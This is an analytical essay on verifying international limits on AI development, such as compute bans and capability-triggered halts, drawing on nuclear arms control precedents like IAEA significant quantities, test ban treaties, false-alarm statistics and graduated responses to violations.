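A secret project would have far fewer chips than a state that breaks out openly. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Having fewer chips slows a project less than one might expect if it can copy. In the example with 100 units, a follower that uses 1% of its chips does its own research at a tenth of the speed, yet it catches up in 28 months instead of 12, because most of its progress still comes from diffusion. Catching up would probably take longer than 28 months, since copying a frontier model also takes chips, which the formula ignores. A small project is also harder to find, so later detection would use up some of the extra 16 months.

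Methods can improve in secret too. If a hidden team kept up the threefold annual gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of one 81 times as large after four years, which would undo much of the benefit of a cap. But a hidden team with few people and chips probably couldn't sustain that pace. If progress fell to a third of its present rate, as one MIRI researcher guesses it would without the top 500 researchers, the gain over four years would be about fourfold.

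A hidden team may gain as much from legal research as from its own discoveries. Plan A would make most AI research public so that governments could see what their rivals were doing. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that covert projects could then use 38% of all the progress made, compared with 7% if researchers worked under strict isolation. A ban that stopped frontier research would leave much less to copy. Under a triggered halt, a secret project would have every method that developers published before the trigger, so the openness that helps testers would also help the project.

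## Which violations are large enough to matter

Inspectors will never catch every violation, so they have to decide which ones are small enough to miss. A Congressional Research Service (1982) paper noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable absolute. They spoke of "adequacy" instead and graded their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to high.

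### The American standard of effective verification

The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, defined it for the Senate during hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned them. By his definition, if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defends the same standard and adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

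According to Gan, an American interagency paper of 9 May 1989 on START, a proposed treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, divided verification into collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Only the first is mainly a technical task. The following month, Scowcroft (1989), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, asked President Bush whether a START treaty "with its inherent verification uncertainties" served American interests.

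Bush signed START two years later. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Joint Staff had repeatedly judged that those uncertainties had little military significance. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* explains that both countries would keep such large forces that only large-scale cheating would matter, and that it would be easy to detect. The draft treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads by its counting rules, so fifty hidden warheads would have added less than 1% to that total.

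AI has no obvious equivalent of this cushion. A large nuclear arsenal still deters a rival that has hidden a few extra weapons, but a country's older models might not protect it from a rival's much better one. Gan's paused leader has a weaker cushion, since it can restart its own programme. A country with fewer such protections must be able to detect smaller violations.

In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added the condition that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even when they posed no immediate risk. This matters for a limit on training compute because a developer could exceed it slightly many times and learn something from each run.

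Governments and experts can disagree about whether a violation matters even when the facts are clear. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did not allow it. Hafemeister calls this a clear violation that would not have helped to shoot down American missiles, while the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists it among the most serious examples of militarily significant cheating. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, such disputes often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. Opponents of an AI agreement would have a similar reason to treat every late declaration as a breakout.

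### Eight kilograms and one month

Nuclear inspectors made the judgement easier by choosing numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency pairs these figures with deadlines for detecting a diversion:

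| Material | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent reactor fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year |

Outside experts advised the agency on the figures in the 1970s. The quantities allow for material lost in manufacture, which is why the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. The deadlines are based loosely on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

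Critics think both the quantities and the deadlines are too generous. In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg of plutonium. They proposed cutting the quantities to roughly one-eighth. The one-month deadline is also too long for plutonium that is already metal, because the agency itself estimates that a state could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

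The agency also struggles to meet its own goal at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. For a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error:

3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

The agency adds cameras, seals and frequent inspections because yearly accounts are not precise enough. Chip-hour accounts at a large data centre have the same weakness, since a small percentage error can hide a whole training run.

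The 8 kg figure is a planning target for inspectors. A state that diverts 1 kg has still broken its agreement. Negotiators on AI could likewise set a low legal limit while planning inspections around a larger violation.

### Two treaties on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for choosing between a threshold and a total ban. The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 meant that each side had to measure the other's tests. The size of the shock that distant seismometers record depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Commonly used formulas relate seismic magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons as follows:

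Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

An explosion at the legal limit of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, or about three times the limit. American officials corrected for the difference between the sites, but Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, says their correction was much too small. Six agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation.

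In 1988 American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet explosion at the test site by tracking how fast its shock wave crushed a cable. President Bush dropped the charge of Soviet violations in 1990, the year a new US-Soviet verification protocol allowed the treaty to enter into force. The protocol let each side make such measurements at any test planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. Hafemeister, who had taken a side in the dispute, believes officials had politicised the finding of violations to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

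The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, so its monitors need to establish only that an explosion took place and that it was nuclear, not its yield. Their network of more than 300 stations records seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces, and was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than that.

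Even a total ban on nuclear tests can leave compliance uncertain. A state could muffle a small explosion in a large cavity, and some experiments release very little nuclear energy. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so governments cannot yet request on-site inspections under it.

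An AI ban that required every chip to be switched off would resemble the 1996 treaty, since inspectors would look for any running cluster. Most proposed bans are closer to the 1974 treaty. They set a FLOP limit and allow smaller runs, so inspectors have to estimate a total from indirect evidence. To avoid a dispute like the one over Semipalatinsk, the parties could train an agreed model at each other's data centres with both sides' meters attached, and use the results to interpret later readings. MIRI's draft also adopts the useful part of the 1990 protocol by starting monitoring at 10²² FLOP, far below its limit of 10²⁴.

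A capability-triggered halt is also a threshold agreement, but testers have no equivalent of the cable. They could calibrate their tests on a model both sides can run, but they still wouldn't know how much more capability further elicitation could reveal in a new model.

Other parts of the precedent carry over poorly to either agreement. A training run looks much like ordinary computing, whereas a nuclear test sends a signal around the world as it happens. Data centres run huge numbers of legal jobs every day, while the superpowers held at most dozens of tests a year in the 1980s. Each FLOP also becomes more useful as algorithms improve, but a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974.

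### How many hidden chips would matter

Inspectors could define a significant quantity of AI chips as the number that can reach the compute limit within a chosen time. The table assumes one year, H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, and the 2025 price that MIRI gives.

| Limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power | Approximate cost of the chips | Most useful evidence |
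|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 63 | 0.06 MW | $2 million | Factory and sales records, informants |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 | 0.6 MW | $20 million | The same, with a better chance of a leak |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63,000 | 63 MW | $2 billion | Satellites, power records and all of the above |

Only the last of these clusters is large enough for satellites to find reliably. Inspectors would probably find the other two only through records of where the chips went or through a whistleblower. A few technicians could run the cluster of 63, and inspectors today would probably miss it. A cluster of 630 is harder to staff and pay for in secret.

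The hidden run on the 63 missed chips would break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it might not matter, because its result might not be new. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025, a secret run of that size would mostly have reproduced what the cheater could have downloaded for free.

The parties could therefore keep MIRI's limit but plan inspections around larger runs, for example 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A state would need about 6,300 H100s to finish a run that size in a year. Satellites might still miss them, but factory records are much more likely to reveal 6,300 missing chips than the 63 needed for a year-long run at the limit.

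The hundredfold margin would shrink as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the legal limit could match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four years. At a sixfold gain, it could do so in about two and a half. The planning figure would therefore have to fall over time, whereas the IAEA can keep using 8 kg because a bomb will always need a similar amount of plutonium.

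Chips also differ from plutonium in being reusable. Eight kilograms of plutonium makes about one bomb, but 63 hidden H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP every year until they wear out. Inspectors who tolerated a hidden cluster because its first run was harmless would have to reconsider that decision every year.

The time a violator has before detection matters as much as the amount of compute a training run needs. If inspectors expect to find a hidden cluster within a month, only a cluster of more than about 760 H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run first. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about 760,000 H100s to finish in that time, and that many would be hard to hide.

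Negotiators can make a violation take longer by capping cluster speed as well as total training compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second and training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at the speed cap, equivalent to 10,000 H100s at peak performance, would need about 6.3 years to reach the FLOP limit at 50% utilisation. *Keep the Future Human* has the same FLOP limit but a speed cap ten times as high, so reaching the limit would take about 7.6 months. Under the rules in *A Narrow Path*, a cluster too small for satellites to detect is also too slow to break the FLOP limit soon, at least until better algorithms require a lower limit.

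### Grading the ways to break a halt

A party can violate a capability-triggered halt in at least four ways, before or after the trigger, and only some of these violations have a natural unit for measuring their size.

| Breach | What its seriousness depends on | Possible proof | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model without declaring it | FLOP used and what the model can do | Chip records, a hidden site, the saved model | Two small runs that the state counted separately |
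| Skipping or weakening a test | What a proper test would have shown | Test logs, a later retest | A missed date, or testers who lacked a technique |
| Withholding a positive result | How far the model is past the trigger, and for how long | Internal messages, a witness | Staff still checking whether the score was real |
| Continuing work after the trigger | FLOP used and the gain in capability | Chip records, new versions of the model | Serving customers, or safety research the treaty allows |

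Under a capability-triggered halt, inspectors can measure an undeclared run in FLOP, as they would under a ban. But a halt permits large runs, so the seriousness of the violation also depends on what the untested model can do. Testers can examine the model later if the state kept it. If the state deleted the files, inspectors may know that somebody ran 10²⁶ FLOP but never learn whether the resulting model was harmless.

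The seriousness of a weakened test is harder to judge because it depends on what a proper test would have found. In the hypothetical treaty, a week of expert work moved the same model from below the trigger to above it. An inspector who later found that the testers had spent two days instead of five could show that they broke the procedure. To show that the breach mattered, someone would have to repeat the test properly, and by then the developer might have trained the model further. It would be harder still to prove that the testers missed an ability on purpose, since honest teams also miss abilities.

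Withholding a result shows the clearest intent but leaves the least physical evidence, perhaps a message and a file. That evidence would most likely come from a whistleblower, and the accused government could claim that the file is forged or that the score came from a faulty test. The delay can be measured in added training compute. If the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s keeps training for 30 days after its staff learn of the result, it does about 1.3 × 10²⁶ more FLOP.

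Even small amounts of work may matter after the trigger, though work at that stage looks easiest to detect because it leaves chip records. MIRI would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which the same site can do in about 34 minutes. Running the model to do research may involve no training at all.

The United States faced a similar choice between limiting objects and limiting abilities in 1989. The treaty on missile defences restricted devices that could substitute for certain radars. Scowcroft's papers say it was becoming harder to tell from outside which satellite sensors had that ability, and that limits on sensors were "neither desirable nor verifiable." The Soviet Union had proposed performance thresholds for devices in space, which American officials called inherently unverifiable. Satellites could check compliance with the same treaty's rule on where radars could stand, which the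 Krasnoyarsk radar broke. American officials also wanted freedom to deploy sensors, so the difficulty of verification suited them.

A treaty could make breaches of a halt easier to grade by setting a fixed consequence for breaking the testing procedure. If a developer missed a test, for example, the parties could treat the model as over the trigger until testers had examined it, so nobody would have to prove what the missing test would have shown. The rule would punish honest mistakes, but a prompt retest would limit the harm. The rule wouldn't help with a model that inspectors don't know about.

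### False alarms and disputed findings

More sensitive inspections produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 500 declared data centres every three months, and each check wrongly flags an innocent site 5% of the time, the usual upper limit in nuclear accounting. They would get about 100 false alarms a year. If one site were cheating and each check caught it 90% of the time, only about one alarm in 29 would be real.

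If inspectors demanded enough evidence to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, they would have about two false alarms a year, but the chance of catching the cheat in one check would fall from 90% to about 44%, assuming the same instruments and normally distributed errors. A second, independent check of every flagged site works better. At the original error rates, it leaves about five false alarms a year and an 81% chance of catching the cheat each quarter. Repeating the quarterly checks also helps, because an innocent site would almost never set off four alarms in a row, but four checks take a year, and the response window may be shorter.

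Gan's model assumes that every finding of cheating is true. If inspectors made one false finding every ten years on average, and the other side restarted development in response, a 36-month pause would have about a 26% chance of ending by mistake. At one false finding every two years, the chance would be 78%.

Under a ban, inspectors can often resolve a doubtful alarm by recounting the chips or rerunning a job. A false alarm about capability does more harm under a halt, because it can stop all training. A retest with new questions would reveal a lucky score, but it might not resolve a dispute over whether the model had cheated or whether the tasks represented a real danger.

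The dispute over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty outlasted the treaty itself. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range, and Russia insisted that the missile could not fly more than 500 km. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could estimate its range from features such as the size of its fuel tanks while Russia covered up unrelated secrets. Russia displayed the missile's launch container in January 2019, but the United States dismissed this because the range could not be established by looking at a container. A government that let foreigners test an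 AI model of its own choosing could expect a similar reply.

Regular inspections under that treaty had stopped in May 2001, ten years after the two countries had eliminated their declared missiles. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), this left the treaty open to violation. Parties to an AI agreement would take the same risk if they ended inspections once everyone had registered their chips.

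A small discrepancy can matter because it may be a sign of a larger violation. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. IAEA chemists found signs in their samples that the country had separated more, on several occasions. The agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held waste from this work, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Similarly, an unexplained 10²² FLOP in a data centre's records would be harmless in itself, but inspectors would want to know whether it was an error or a trace of a larger programme.

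### Responding in steps

Governments need responses between ignoring a finding and leaving the agreement. Instructions to American negotiators, now in the Reagan Library, said that the United States would conclude no new strategic arms agreement until the Krasnoyarsk radar was dealt with. The United States stayed in the missile-defence treaty while withholding a new arms agreement that the Soviet Union wanted. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

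For AI, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate from there. The parties could agree on more detailed steps in advance, matched to how strong the evidence is and how much harm the suspected breach could do:

| State of the evidence | Possible response under a ban | Possible response under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained reading | Ask for records and rerun a sample of jobs | Ask for the test logs |
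| A second check agrees | Inspect the site and switch off the chips in question | Retest with foreign witnesses and suspend use of the model in research |
| The state refuses access | Treat the site as in breach and impose sanctions | Treat the model as over the trigger and impose sanctions |
| Proof of a significant violation | Shut the site, or let other parties suspend their own limits | Stop all of the developer's training, or let other parties suspend theirs |

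The first steps should be cheap to reverse, because many alarms will be false. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, closing a site with 100,000 H100s for a week costs about $34 million. If inspectors closed a site of that size after each of 100 false alarms a year, the total would be $3.4 billion. If they waited for the second check, it would be about $170 million.

Each step also takes time. If the parties allow 30 days for an explanation, 30 for an inspection and 30 for a vote, three months pass before they do anything that hurts the violator. In Gan's main example, that is a quarter of the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause and more than half two years later. The United States publicly accused Russia over the missile in 2014 but did not leave the INF Treaty until 2019. An AI agreement would need a precautionary shutdown that starts while the parties are still arguing, and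 governments might accept one more readily if the treaty required them to pay compensation for false accusations.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification, reached a fairly hopeful conclusion: with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would shrink to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed. Governments would first need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need an inspection system, even an incomplete one, with legal powers already in place and gaps they could close quickly given the political will.

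His conclusion applies mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it offers little reassurance about a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. For a capability-triggered halt, it applies to the search for undeclared runs and to the chip records after the trigger, but not to judging whether a capability test was too easy, which nuclear inspectors never had to do.
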